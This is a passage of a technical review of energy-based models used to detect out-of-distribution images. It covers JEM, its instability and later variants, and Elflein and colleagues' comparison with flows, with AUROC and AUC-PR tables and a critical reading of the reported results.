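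Training can also raise the energy of constant images without using negative samples from the model. In *Equilibrium Matching*, Wang and Du (2025) trained a network on mixtures of images and noise to predict a gradient that points from image to noise and is zero at real images. A version with an explicit energy scored 1.00 on constant images, which were the hardest test for the 2019 model. It scored only 0.55 on SVHN and 0.49 on Textures, no better than the 2019 model.

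Wang and colleagues got better results from the same 2025 model by scoring inputs with the length of the energy gradient instead of the energy itself. The AUROC rose from 0.303 to 0.885 on SVHN and from 0.533 to 0.641 on Textures. The gradient length is the square root of the reconstruction error used by Zhai and colleagues, who had found the opposite, with energy the better score on almost every dataset.

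Energy and the length of its gradient can disagree about how unusual an input is, as a Gaussian with two independent coordinates shows. If the standard deviations are 10 and 0.1, an input at 0 on the wide coordinate and 0.12 on the narrow one has energy 0.72. The average for samples from the Gaussian is 1, so by energy the input looks more normal than average. But its gradient has length 12, above the typical value of about 10, because gradients give extra weight to directions in which the data hardly vary. An image can likewise have low energy overall and still differ from the training data in one of these directions. Switching to the gradient does not always help, though, because the two scores rank all inputs identically for a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction.

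## Grathwohl and colleagues' classifier trained as an energy model

Du and Mordatch's CIFAR-10 model was a poor outlier detector and did not use the images' class labels. Later in 2019, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues pointed out in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that an ordinary classifier already defines an energy function. They trained a single network both to classify images and to model their density, and called it a Joint Energy-based Model (JEM).

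### The energy function inside a classifier

A classifier computes one logit f_y(x) for each class y, and the softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

Grathwohl and colleagues reinterpret each logit as the negative energy of an image together with a label, E(x, y) = -f_y(x). This gives a joint density over images and labels,

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z,

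with one constant Z for all images and all labels. Summing over the labels gives the density of the image alone:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z, so E(x) = -log Σ_y exp(f_y(x)).

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the softmax formula, so the network classifies exactly as before. JEM uses the same energy formula as the classifier energy score, but its training fits exp(-E(x))/Z to the images, which makes it a trained energy model.

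JEM uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, to represent density. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give class probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and an energy of -2.41. Adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy to -7.41, which makes the density 148 times as high. The usual classification loss is the same in both cases, so it does not directly control the logits' overall level.

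### Training both parts at once

JEM maximises the joint log-likelihood of images and labels, split as

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x).

The first term is the usual cross-entropy objective for classifiers, which Grathwohl and colleagues could compute exactly. For the second, they used Du and Mordatch's method with the same buffer size and restart rate, but with 20 sampling steps per update instead of 60. The noise was again too weak, with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of the 1.41 that the step size requires.

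For a training image x⁺ with label y and a negative sample x⁻, the loss to minimise is

[E(x⁺, y) - E(x⁺)] + [E(x⁺) - E(x⁻)] = E(x⁺, y) - E(x⁻).

The first bracket is the cross-entropy and the second is the density part. The paper's pseudocode gives the second bracket the opposite sign, which would raise the energy of the training images.

A sampler with a finite number of steps gives a biased gradient, and Grathwohl and colleagues chose this split to keep that bias out of the classification term. The separation is incomplete because E(x⁺) cancels in the sum. As a result, training images only raise the logit of their own class, and only the negative samples lower logits, so poor samples can still harm the classifier.

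JEM used a Wide ResNet, a standard image classifier, without batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics of the whole batch. It worked well, classifying 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard Wide ResNet. Removing batch normalisation caused most of this loss, raising the error from 4.2% to 6.4% on its own.

Splitting the same likelihood as log p(x|y) + log p(y) reduced the accuracy to 30.1%. Earlier work, including Du and Mordatch's class-conditional model, had used this version. It treats each class as a separate energy model, p(x|y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z_y, with its own unknown constant Z_y. Classification depends on comparing logits between classes, but this loss never compares them. For example, adding 10 to the "car" logit of every image raises it equally for real cars and for the negative samples of cars, so the loss does not change.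 But any image whose car logit was less than 10 below its highest logit will now be classified as a car.

The method of drawing negative samples matters much less. Choosing a label first and then sampling an image for that label produced better-looking images and lowered accuracy only from 92.9% to 91.2%.

### Three scores for outliers

Grathwohl and colleagues tested three ways of scoring inputs with a model trained on CIFAR-10. The first is the density p(x), which ranks inputs in the same order as the energy. The second is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the classifier gives its top class and the standard baseline for OOD detection. The third, which they named approximate mass, is the negative length of the gradient of log p(x). The table gives the AUROC for each score and, for comparison, for the density of Du and Mordatch's model and the top-class probability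 of an ordinary Wide ResNet.

| Outliers | Density, Du and Mordatch | Density, JEM | Gradient, JEM | Top class, JEM | Top class, ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| CelebA | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 interpolations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Constant | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
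| Uniform noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.97 |

JEM's density detects most kinds of outliers better than the other density models do. It improves on Du and Mordatch's model on everything except interpolations and noise, and both models score perfectly on noise. In the same tests, Glow scored 0.05 on SVHN and 0.57 on CelebA.

An ordinary classifier detects four of the six kinds of outlier better than JEM's density does, by AUROC margins of 0.12 to 0.48. The density does better only on faces and noise. An AUROC of 0.67 means that the outlier gets the higher likelihood in a third of the pairs, although Grathwohl and colleagues wrote that JEM consistently gives in-distribution data higher likelihoods. On constant images JEM's AUROC was 0.51, which is chance, although they described it as the only generative model whose likelihood was predictive there. The test used an image with every value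 set to 0, so JEM gave a blank image a higher likelihood than about half of the CIFAR-10 test set.

They suggested that labels might explain the improvement over Du and Mordatch's model, but noted that labels did little to help Glow, whose class-conditional version scored 0.07 on SVHN. The two energy models also differ in network and training procedure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of labels.

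Joint training made the top-class probability a much better score on faces and a slightly better one on CIFAR-100, but a worse one on the other four datasets, and its detection performance on noise fell from 0.97 to 0.41. JEM is often more confident about the class of random noise than about that of a real photograph, even though it gives noise the higher energy every time. This can happen because confidence depends on the differences between logits, while energy depends mostly on their level. For example, logits of -20, -30 and -30 give a top-class probability of almost 1 and an energy of 20.

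### The gradient as a test of typicality

The third score is meant to catch points that have high density but lie outside the typical set. Grathwohl and colleagues reasoned that such a point must be surrounded by low density, so the density must change quickly nearby and the gradient of log p(x) should have a large norm. In the typical set, the density should change more slowly. Because Z is constant, the gradient of log p(x) equals -∇E(x), and Wang and colleagues later used the norm of this gradient as a score.

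The reasoning holds on the slopes of a narrow peak but not at the top, where the gradient is zero. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian used earlier, the gradient's length is about 55 at almost every sample but 0 at the all-grey image, so the score would rate that image as the most normal input.

Du and Mordatch's model shows this failure in practice. When Grathwohl and colleagues applied the gradient score to it, the AUROC on constant images was 0.0, meaning that the constant images had shorter gradients than every test image. Compared with likelihood, the gradient score raised the model's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.84 on SVHN and from 0.50 to 0.55 on CIFAR-100, but lowered it on faces, interpolations and constant images. For JEM, the gradient score was better on every kind of outlier except noise, which both scores separate perfectly. Grathwohl and colleagues' claim that the gradient greatly outperforms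 likelihood for both energy models therefore holds for JEM but only partly for Du and Mordatch's model.

For Glow, the gradient score tended to do well where likelihood did badly, and vice versa. The gradient score reached 0.95 on SVHN but only 0.29 on CelebA and 0.27 on interpolations. A user who does not know what the outliers will look like would not know which score to trust.

JEM's gradient score is more consistent across these sets than the ordinary classifier's top-class probability. Its lowest AUROC is 0.75, while the classifier's lowest is 0.62, on faces. But the gradient score is worse on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and constant images, and it averages 0.83 over all six sets, against 0.86 for the classifier. These results don't show that generative training produced a clearly better detector.

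### What the density responded to

To see what the density measured, Grathwohl and colleagues sorted JEM's generated images by log p(x). Each class's values clustered around a different average. Cars had the highest average, and the 100 images with the highest density were all cars.

Differences in average energy between classes make a single threshold less useful. Suppose cars have an average energy of -10 and frogs -6. An outlier with an energy of -8 looks more unusual than a typical car but more normal than a typical frog, so a threshold strict enough to catch it would also reject most frogs.

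This doesn't necessarily mean that the model fits the data badly. The ten classes are equally common in CIFAR-10, so a correct density assigns each a tenth of the probability. If pictures of cars vary less than pictures of frogs, the cars' tenth is spread over a smaller volume, so the density there must be higher. Differences in entropy between datasets have the same effect.

Within a class, the images with the highest density had a centred object on a white background, and those with the lowest had colourful backgrounds, such as a forest. Serrà and colleagues found that flows assign higher density to simple images, and JEM shows the same pattern here, which fits the chance-level result on constant images. However, this evidence is qualitative and comes from generated samples rather than photographs.

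In the replay buffer, samples that had recently restarted from noise almost always looked like frogs, and old ones almost always looked like cars. Cars had the lowest energy, and a sampler with little noise would be expected to keep moving towards lower energy. Grathwohl and colleagues thought this pattern was probably an artefact of keeping samples in a buffer.

### Instability and cost

Grathwohl and colleagues reported that JEM was hard to train. The models behind their results regularly diverged. The loss blew up, the network became useless, and they had to restart training. They traced the problem to the buffer, which occasionally supplied a sample with even higher energy than random noise. The gradient for that sample was orders of magnitude larger than for the rest of the batch and destabilized the network.

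Grathwohl and colleagues tried clipping the gradients, clipping the energies and ignoring unusual samples, but none of these stabilised training without harming the results. Only a lower learning rate or more sampling steps helped consistently, and both slowed learning. When training became unstable, they usually went back to a saved copy of the network and continued with a different random seed. Late in training, when this worked less well, they raised the number of sampling steps from 20 to 40.

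When Grathwohl and colleagues started every sample from noise instead of using the buffer, they needed at least 80 steps per update, and even those models eventually diverged. It is also hard to tell whether training is working, because nobody can compute the likelihood of an energy model. Looking at samples helps with images but not with most other kinds of data.

Grathwohl and colleagues describe the extra computation as small in their abstract, but in their discussion they say this kind of training is orders of magnitude slower than training a classifier. Each sampling step takes about as much computation as one ordinary training update, so an update with 20 steps takes roughly 20 times as much. Each model took about 36 hours to train on one GPU.

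### A replication in 2026

Restarts and adjustments during training make it hard to know how typical the published model was. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, retrained JEM on CIFAR-10 in two runs that differed only in their random seed, using 40 sampling steps from the beginning. The better run classified 92.88% of test images correctly, almost exactly the original figure, but the energy separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN less well than the original score of 0.67.

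| Training epoch | AUROC on SVHN, first run | AUROC on SVHN, second run |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.486 | 0.348 |
| 45 | 0.424 | 0.338 |
| 65 | 0.558 | 0.544 |
| 85 | 0.418 | 0.522 |
| 105 | 0.568 | 0.580 |
| 115 (first run) or 120 (second run) | 0.497 | 0.608 |

Both runs began by ranking house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 images. The second run's AUROC then improved, while the first's moved back and forth across 0.5. A developer could not have seen this from the first run's accuracy, which changed only from 92.21% to 92.08% between epochs 65 and 85 while its AUROC dropped from 0.558 to 0.418. The developer would need examples of the outliers to choose the best checkpoint.

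Two runs are too few to estimate how often JEM gets the direction right, but they show that JEM does not reliably reproduce the original 0.67. Knopov likewise concluded that JEM does not consistently assign higher likelihoods to in-distribution data.

The energy did better on outliers other than house numbers. About ten epochs before the two runs collapsed, its AUROCs were 0.64 and 0.62 on CIFAR-100, about 0.73 on Textures in both runs, and between 0.77 and 0.79 on two scene datasets, LSUN and iSUN. House numbers were the hardest of the five sets, even though they look far less like CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100 images do. Visual difference alone is therefore a poor guide to which outliers receive high energy, probably because simple images tend to receive lower energy.

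Knopov also ran 20 sampling steps on each test image before computing its energy. This made detection worse in all ten combinations of checkpoint and outlier set that he tested. On SVHN at epoch 105 of the first run, the AUROC fell from 0.568 to 0.500. One plausible reason is that the sampler also moves outliers toward low energy, which removes part of the energy difference used to detect them.

Both runs collapsed, at epochs 116 and 122. Two more runs with a modified sampler also collapsed, and the modification did not consistently improve detection. In the two runs where the collapse was recorded, the average energy of the negative samples jumped from about -0.3 to more than 37, while that of the training images rose to no more than 1. This fits the original explanation that a bad sample in the buffer triggers the collapse, but Knopov did not keep the records needed to identify the sample.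 Each run took 27 to 31 hours on an A100 GPU.

### Replacing or improving the sampler

Several groups have tried to make joint training more stable and reduce the compute it needs. *No MCMC for me* (2020) replaces Langevin sampling with a second network that learns to generate the negative samples. Its models had higher AUROCs than JEM on all but one set of outliers, but lower ones than HDGE, a contrastive training method that does not use full generative modelling.

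*JEM++* (2021) keeps the sampler but limits the size of each step and starts new samples from blurry class averages with added variation instead of pure noise. These starting points resemble real images closely enough for batch normalisation to work. In its tests, the original JEM regularly diverged before epoch 60. The recommended version of JEM++ was much more stable, reached 93.5% accuracy and cut the time per epoch from 30.1 to 20.1 minutes. The most stable version did not diverge but took 32.5 minutes per epoch.

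Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, found that JEM's energy function was extremely sharp. They smoothed it with an optimiser that searches for network weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. They also stopped using cropped and padded images in the density term, because the model had learned to reproduce the padding. Accuracy rose to 95.5%, and the FID improved from 38.4 to 9.41 with only five sampling steps. Yang and colleagues also report better outlier detection than JEM.

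*Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes a version of the model that does not diverge and classifies more accurately, but attributes the gain to the training procedure itself rather than to the generative part. One variant defines the density only on the training images, so it cannot generate new images or assign a likelihood to unfamiliar ones. Such a model may be a better classifier without having a density usable for detecting outliers.

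### Joint training with adversarial examples

More recent work borrows from adversarial training, which makes a classifier robust by training it on images altered slightly to fool it. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the average difference in energy between clean images and their altered versions. It was 10.18 for an ordinary classifier, 5.93 for JEM and 0.89 for their own model, which they trained to close the gap. Their model classified 68.76% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a strong attack. But closing the gap also removes the signal that an energy detector would need to flag the altered images.

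Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, changed the density objective itself. Their model, DAT, learns to tell real images from negative samples, using the loss

-log σ(-E(x⁺)) - log(1 - σ(-E(x⁻))),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(-t)). The negative samples start as unrelated photographs, which gradient descent then moves toward low energy. The classification part uses ordinary adversarial training.

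This loss nearly eliminates the influence of the kind of sample that destabilised JEM. The gradient that raises a negative sample's energy is multiplied by σ(-E(x⁻)), which is close to 1 when the energy is very low and close to 0 when it is high. At an energy of 37, as in Knopov's collapses, the factor is about 10⁻¹⁶. Yin and colleagues trained five models on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and none diverged.

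In exchange, the model does not learn a density. Yin and colleagues show that with unlimited data, a flexible enough network and a perfect search for negative samples, the energy would be exactly 0 wherever real images occur and at least 0 elsewhere. This could help outlier detection, because cars would no longer have lower energy than frogs, nor white backgrounds lower energy than forests. But an outlier could also have an energy of exactly 0, so even the ideal solution does not guarantee detection.

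The table compares AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. The first row comes from Grathwohl and colleagues and the others from Yin and colleagues. RATIO trains an adversarially robust classifier and uses auxiliary outliers to lower its confidence on unfamiliar images.

| Model and score | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, energy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| DAT, energy | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
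| JEM, top class | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| DAT, top class | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, top class | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| RATIO, top class | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

DAT's energy is a considerably better detector than JEM's, but it still does worse than the same network's top-class probability on both sets of real photographs. As with JEM, energy does better on noise. On the photographs, DAT's top-class scores are nearly identical to those of a classifier with adversarial training alone, so adding the generative part did not help there. On ImageNet, it made detection slightly worse, and the AUROC with SVHN as the outliers fell from 0.92 to 0.88.

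The improvement in the energy score also has more than one possible cause. DAT's negative samples started from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of photographs, so DAT was in effect trained with auxiliary outliers, while JEM was trained only on CIFAR-10 and noise. DAT also used a different network and adversarial training. Yin and colleagues trained another version of DAT whose negative samples started from noise. It classified equally well, but they compared it with the main version only on classification, robustness and image quality.

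Small deliberate changes to the outliers weaken the energy score considerably. When Yin and colleagues altered each outlier slightly to lower its energy, DAT's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.60 on SVHN and from 0.85 to 0.66 on CIFAR-100. JEM's AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.89 to 0.07 under a comparable attack on its top-class probability.

Almost all of these experiments used images. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly tested joint energy models on other kinds of data, so it is unclear how much of their weakness as detectors comes from the training method and how much from the peculiarities of image data.

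## A controlled test of energy models on tabular and image data

Du and Mordatch's model and JEM differed from the flows in many ways, so their results leave open whether they detect outliers better because they are energy models. Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled comparison in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*. They trained the same network as an energy model in three ways and compared the results with a flow and an ordinary classifier. In separate experiments, they added labels, changed the inputs and altered the architecture.

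The study began with two possible reasons why energy models might do better than flows. The first was that a flow has to be invertible, so it must model every dimension of an image, including those that carry no content, whereas an energy model can discard them. The second was that some energy models, such as JEM, also learn from class labels.

### Three training methods

The image model was a 10-layer Wide ResNet, much smaller than the 28-layer version in JEM, and the tabular model was a plain five-layer network. The three training methods differ in how they deal with the unknown constant Z.

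For contrastive divergence, Elflein and colleagues followed the method of Du and Mordatch, which draws negative samples using Langevin sampling and a replay buffer. Training consistently diverged with JEM's 20 sampling steps per update, so they used 100.

Score matching needs no negative samples. It fits -∇E(x), the gradient of log p(x), which does not involve Z. The sliced version used here minimises the average of

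½‖∇E(x)‖² - vᵀ∇²E(x)v

over training examples x and random directions v. The loss is low when the energy is flat at each training example and curves upwards around it, as at the bottom of a valley. Zhai and colleagues' version added noise to the examples instead. Since the sliced loss looks only at training examples, nothing in it directly controls the energy far away from them.

VERA, the method introduced in *No MCMC for me*, trains a second network to generate the negative samples. It relies on the identity

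log Z = max over q of [⟨-E(x)⟩_q + H(q)],

where q is any distribution over inputs and H(q) is its entropy. The generator is trained towards this maximum, so it should produce inputs that have low energy but are also diverse. In practice, Elflein and colleagues multiplied the entropy by 0.0001 to keep training stable. This is equivalent to multiplying every energy by 10,000, so the generator mostly seeks low energy, much like Du and Mordatch's sampler with its weak noise.

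The baselines were Glow for images, a simpler flow for tabular data, and the classifier energy score of the same kind of network trained only to classify.

### The outliers and AUC-PR

Elflein and colleagues used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, and two tabular datasets, Segment and Sensorless, as in-distribution data. For CIFAR-10, the outliers were CIFAR-100, CelebA, LSUN, SVHN and Textures. For FashionMNIST, they were MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and NotMNIST (letters in many typefaces). Segment describes small patches of outdoor photographs, and Sensorless describes the electric currents in motors. For both tabular datasets, the researchers removed one or two classes from the training data and used them as outliers.

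They called all of these outliers natural. The non-natural outliers were noise, constant inputs and, for the image models, unscaled images with pixel values from 0 to 255. Natural outliers test whether a model recognises content, while non-natural ones lie further from the data and test whether the energy keeps rising with distance.

The test used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) as its measure. As the energy threshold rises, more inputs are accepted as in-distribution. Recall is the share of in-distribution inputs accepted, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are in-distribution. AUC-PR is the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. In the earlier example with in-distribution energies of 1, 2, 3 and 6 and outlier energies of 4, 5 and 8, precision is 1 at the first three in-distribution inputs and 4/6 at the last, so the average is 0.92. The AUROC for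 the same example was 0.83.

AUC-PR cannot fall to zero, even for the worst possible ranking. Suppose there are equally many in-distribution inputs and outliers, and every outlier comes first. By the time recall reaches r, the detector has accepted all the outliers, so precision is r/(1 + r). The area is

∫₀¹ r/(1 + r) dr = 1 - ln 2 ≈ 0.307.

In *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) proved that this floor depends only on the balance between the two classes. If a share π of the inputs is in-distribution, the floor is 1 + (1 - π) ln(1 - π)/π.

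Elflein and colleagues report AUC-PR in percent, and the value 30.69 appears repeatedly in their tables. This is the lowest possible score, and it means that every outlier looked more normal than every in-distribution input. Guessing gives 50. Scores this low also affect their summaries, which average percentage changes. Going from 31 to 50 counts as a 61% improvement, although the result only matches guessing, while the same 19-point gain from 75 to 94 counts as 25%.

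### No consistent advantage over flows

The table shows AUC-PR in percent for all the natural outliers, and for constant images with CIFAR-10.

| Training data | Outliers | Flow | Contrastive divergence | Score matching | VERA | Classifier energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 74.7 | 43.9 | 57.7 | 74.0 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 63.0 | 54.4 | 52.8 | 67.4 | 65.2 |
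| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 31.6 | 60.7 | 45.8 | 37.3 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 50.2 | 76.2 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 39.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 30.9 | 58.8 | 47.2 | 31.5 | 45.3 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 62.2 | 50.5 | 59.0 | 78.1 | 69.1 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 49.0 | 31.7 | 67.9 | 67.5 | 82.5 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 93.7 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 76.2 | 50.9 |
| Segment | Removed class | 99.1 | 98.2 | 79.4 | 94.6 | 33.4 |
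| Sensorless | Removed classes | 94.4 | 72.8 | 67.1 | 45.7 | 33.0 |

Elflein and colleagues report that AUC-PR was on average 11.9% higher than the flow's for contrastive divergence and 4.3% higher for VERA, but 4.3% lower for score matching. They do not explain how they calculated these averages. A simple mean of the percentage changes over their 20 pairs of datasets gives about +2% for contrastive divergence, -4% for VERA and -13% for score matching. On either calculation, no training method has a large advantage.

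Contrastive divergence's average improvement over the flow comes from a few pairs on which the flow did very badly. It nearly doubled the flow's AUC-PR on SVHN and constant images and did much better on Textures, but it was worse on the other eight natural outlier sets. All five detectors averaged between 52 and 57 on the five natural sets for CIFAR-10, barely better than guessing.

The scores also vary widely between runs. Contrastive divergence scores 60.7 ± 24.6 on SVHN. If the second number is a standard deviation, as seems likely, a run one deviation below the mean would score about 36, and a run one deviation above would score about 85. The result for constant images is 58.8 ± 28.2. Knopov's two JEM runs later showed similar instability.

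However, contrastive divergence consistently failed when trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST. It scored 31.7 ± 0.9, which means it gave nearly all handwritten digits lower energy than clothing. The flow did much better, scoring 49.0, although flows are known to do badly on this pair.

VERA's results differed between implementations. In the original tests in *No MCMC for me*, which used labels and the larger 28-layer network, VERA had an AUROC of 0.83 on SVHN and 0.33 on CelebA. Elflein and colleagues' version did poorly on SVHN and well on CelebA, even when they added labels.

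The gains look much larger against the classifier energy score, at 62.9% for contrastive divergence, 55.0% for VERA and 36.4% for score matching. Much of this comes from the tabular data and non-natural inputs, where the classifier often scored close to the minimum. The classifier beat contrastive divergence on five of the eight natural image sets.

The flow did better than every energy model on both tabular datasets. Flows therefore do not seem to be bad detectors in general, which agrees with the later finding that they rarely produce reversed rankings on tabular data.

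Elflein and colleagues concluded that the ability to discard dimensions plays only a minor role, because all energy models have it but did not consistently beat flows. In a master's thesis submitted shortly afterwards, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021), Elflein tested the idea more directly, using a flow that compresses CIFAR-10 images to 128 dimensions before modelling their density. This flow scored 53.2 on CIFAR-100, 61 on CelebA and 22.5 on SVHN, which Elflein judged no significant improvement. But 22.5 is below the lowest possible score for equal classes, so this experiment must have used a different class balance, and its scores are not directly comparable with those of the ordinary flow.

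### Adding labels

Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate instead of what an image shows. Elflein and colleagues suspected the same of energy models, which would then give almost any photograph low energy. If they were right, training the network to recognise classes should help with natural outliers, because the energy would depend more on content.

To test this, they added a classification loss to each of the three methods, as in JEM. On average, AUC-PR rose by 29.6% on natural outliers and fell by 11.7% on non-natural ones. The next table shows the results for contrastive divergence and for an experiment on classifier features described below.

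| Training data | Outliers | Images only | With labels | On classifier features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 50.5 | 49.8 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 43.9 | 50.2 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 54.4 | 53.1 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 60.7 | 45.1 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 76.2 | 46.6 | 98.6 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 50.5 | 93.9 | 90.5 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 31.7 | 83.5 | 93.1 |
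| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 76.9 | 98.0 | 88.1 |

On FashionMNIST, labels fixed the failure on handwritten digits and helped with all three training methods. On CIFAR-10, they lowered the average on natural outliers by 10.8% for contrastive divergence and 1.2% for VERA, and raised it by 7.3% for score matching. Grathwohl and colleagues had suggested that labels might explain why JEM's density detected outliers better than Du and Mordatch's. This experiment, which varied the labels but kept the network and training method the same, gives that explanation little support on CIFAR-10.

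The largest gain from labels was on Sensorless, where VERA went from 45.7 to 90.4. Another experiment on this dataset in Elflein's thesis used a joint model trained by contrastive divergence with a different classification loss, and dropped one part of the loss at a time. The full model scored 95.6 on the removed classes. Dropping the classification part only lowered this to 94.7, but dropping the density part lowered it to 78.9 and lowered the score on constant inputs from almost 100 to 44.8. Labels hardly mattered in this set-up, and the model without them did far better than contrastive divergence in the main comparison, which scored 72.8 ± 16.2. Some of the apparent benefit of labels on Sensorless may therefore come from poor runs of the unlabelled model.

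Labels probably harmed detection of non-natural outliers because they changed the energy far from the data. When Elflein and colleagues scaled inputs to increasingly large values, models with a heavily weighted classification loss assigned them exponentially increasing density, as ordinary classifiers can. On unrescaled images, the CIFAR-10 model trained by score matching with labels scored 30.69. If the density keeps growing like this, Z is infinite and the energy does not define a probability distribution.

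In the thesis, Elflein prevented this by using only negative weights to turn the last hidden layer's outputs into logits. Those outputs are always zero or more, so as they grow they can only lower the logits and raise the energy. For score matching with labels on CIFAR-10, this constraint raised the result on unrescaled images from 30.69 to 100. It also raised the results on SVHN from 46.5 to 71.0 and on CelebA from 57.2 to 81.9, gains that do not follow from the argument about distant inputs. Elflein suggested that the constraint also regularises training, but did not test this. For the model trained on FashionMNIST, however, the result on MNIST fell from 99.2 to 89.1.

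### Training on a classifier's features

Labels can also help indirectly. Elflein and colleagues trained a classifier and fitted energy models to the features it computed after its convolutional layers, instead of to pixels. AUC-PR on natural outliers rose by 53.7% on average, and this time CIFAR-10 benefited as much as FashionMNIST. Each training method gained about 50% on CIFAR-10. Contrastive divergence reached 97.4 on SVHN with a spread of 1.2, compared with 24.6 on pixels.

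Having fewer dimensions cannot explain much of this improvement, at least on FashionMNIST, where the features had 640 dimensions and the images 784. The main change was in the kind of information the energy model received. Kirichenko and colleagues' flows had also improved when trained on features, so the benefit is not specific to energy models.

The classifier energy score achieved only 47.5 on SVHN, slightly worse than guessing, for a classifier trained in the same way. An energy model fitted to such a classifier's features almost solved the task. The features must therefore contain enough information to separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, even though the energy computed from the logits does not separate them.

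On non-natural outliers, AUC-PR rose by 11.0% on average, but some individual results were very poor. On CIFAR-10, contrastive divergence and VERA both scored 30.69 on unrescaled images, and VERA's score on noise dropped from 100 to 36.2. A model fitted to a classifier's features can only be as reliable as those features, which may not behave sensibly for inputs unlike anything the classifier has seen.

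### Bottlenecks and smooth noise

The remaining experiments tried to change or reveal what an energy model learns without labels. In one, Elflein and colleagues borrowed the idea of a bottleneck from Kirichenko and colleagues and inserted one after every block of the network, compressing the features to a fifth of their size. They reported gains on natural outliers for CIFAR-10 of 20.2% for contrastive divergence, 14.8% for score matching and 19.7% for VERA.

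These gains do not match the full scores in the appendix. With contrastive divergence on CIFAR-10, the bottleneck raised the score on SVHN from 60.7 to 78.0, but lowered it on Textures from 76.2 to 63.5 and on LSUN from 54.4 to 43.8. The average percentage change over the five natural sets is about -2% for contrastive divergence, +2% for score matching and -1% for VERA. On FashionMNIST, the corresponding averages are about +38%, +2% and +8%. Elflein's thesis repeats both sets of figures without resolving the difference. The bottleneck may well help on FashionMNIST, but the scores do not support a general benefit on CIFAR-10.

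In a more direct test, Elflein and colleagues used artificial images made from random noise. Adapting a test by Serrà and colleagues, they averaged the noise over blocks of increasing size to make it smoother, then computed the density of 1,000 images at each level of smoothness. Energy models trained without labels assigned higher density to smoother noise, as flows do. The density from a model trained with labels hardly changed. Adding a bottleneck to a model trained without labels raised the density of FashionMNIST images relative to the noise.

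Elflein and colleagues wrote that averaging isolates the effect of smoothness from other image statistics, but averaging also reduces contrast. For example, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 independent pixels divides the standard deviation by four. The models may have assigned lower energy because of low contrast, smoothness or both. In each case, the difference would come from low-level properties, since none of the images shows an object.

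They also took FashionMNIST images and repeatedly changed them to increase their density under each model. The clothing became almost unrecognisable under the unlabelled model, while most images still looked like their original class under the labelled model. An image can therefore have very low energy in an unlabelled model without looking like clothing. This comparison is visual and covers a few examples, but it agrees with the noise experiment and with the low energies of handwritten digits.

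The evidence that unlabelled energy models rely on low-level features is strongest for FashionMNIST, where the results from adding labels during training, using classifier features and the noise experiment all support it. For CIFAR-10, the evidence is mainly the improvement from classifier features, because adding labels during training did not help consistently. This may be because a small network trained on two objectives at once learns less useful features than one trained only to classify, but the experiments do not test this.

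### Limits of the comparison

The workshop paper used a small network, so larger energy models might behave differently. For example, a model from the same year by Du, Li and colleagues detected SVHN well without labels, using changes to the network and its training that Elflein and colleagues did not test.

They also chose which version of each energy model to keep by measuring AUC-PR on validation data from some of the outlier sets. These were CelebA and CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10, MNIST and KMNIST for FashionMNIST, and 10% of the removed classes for the tabular data. A developer who doesn't know what the outliers will look like could not do this, so the energy models' results are probably somewhat optimistic. The flow and classifier seem to have had no such help, because their training stopped according to likelihood and accuracy. This makes it more convincing that the energy models had no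 consistent advantage over flows. Contrastive divergence failed on MNIST even though it was one of the sets used to select the model.

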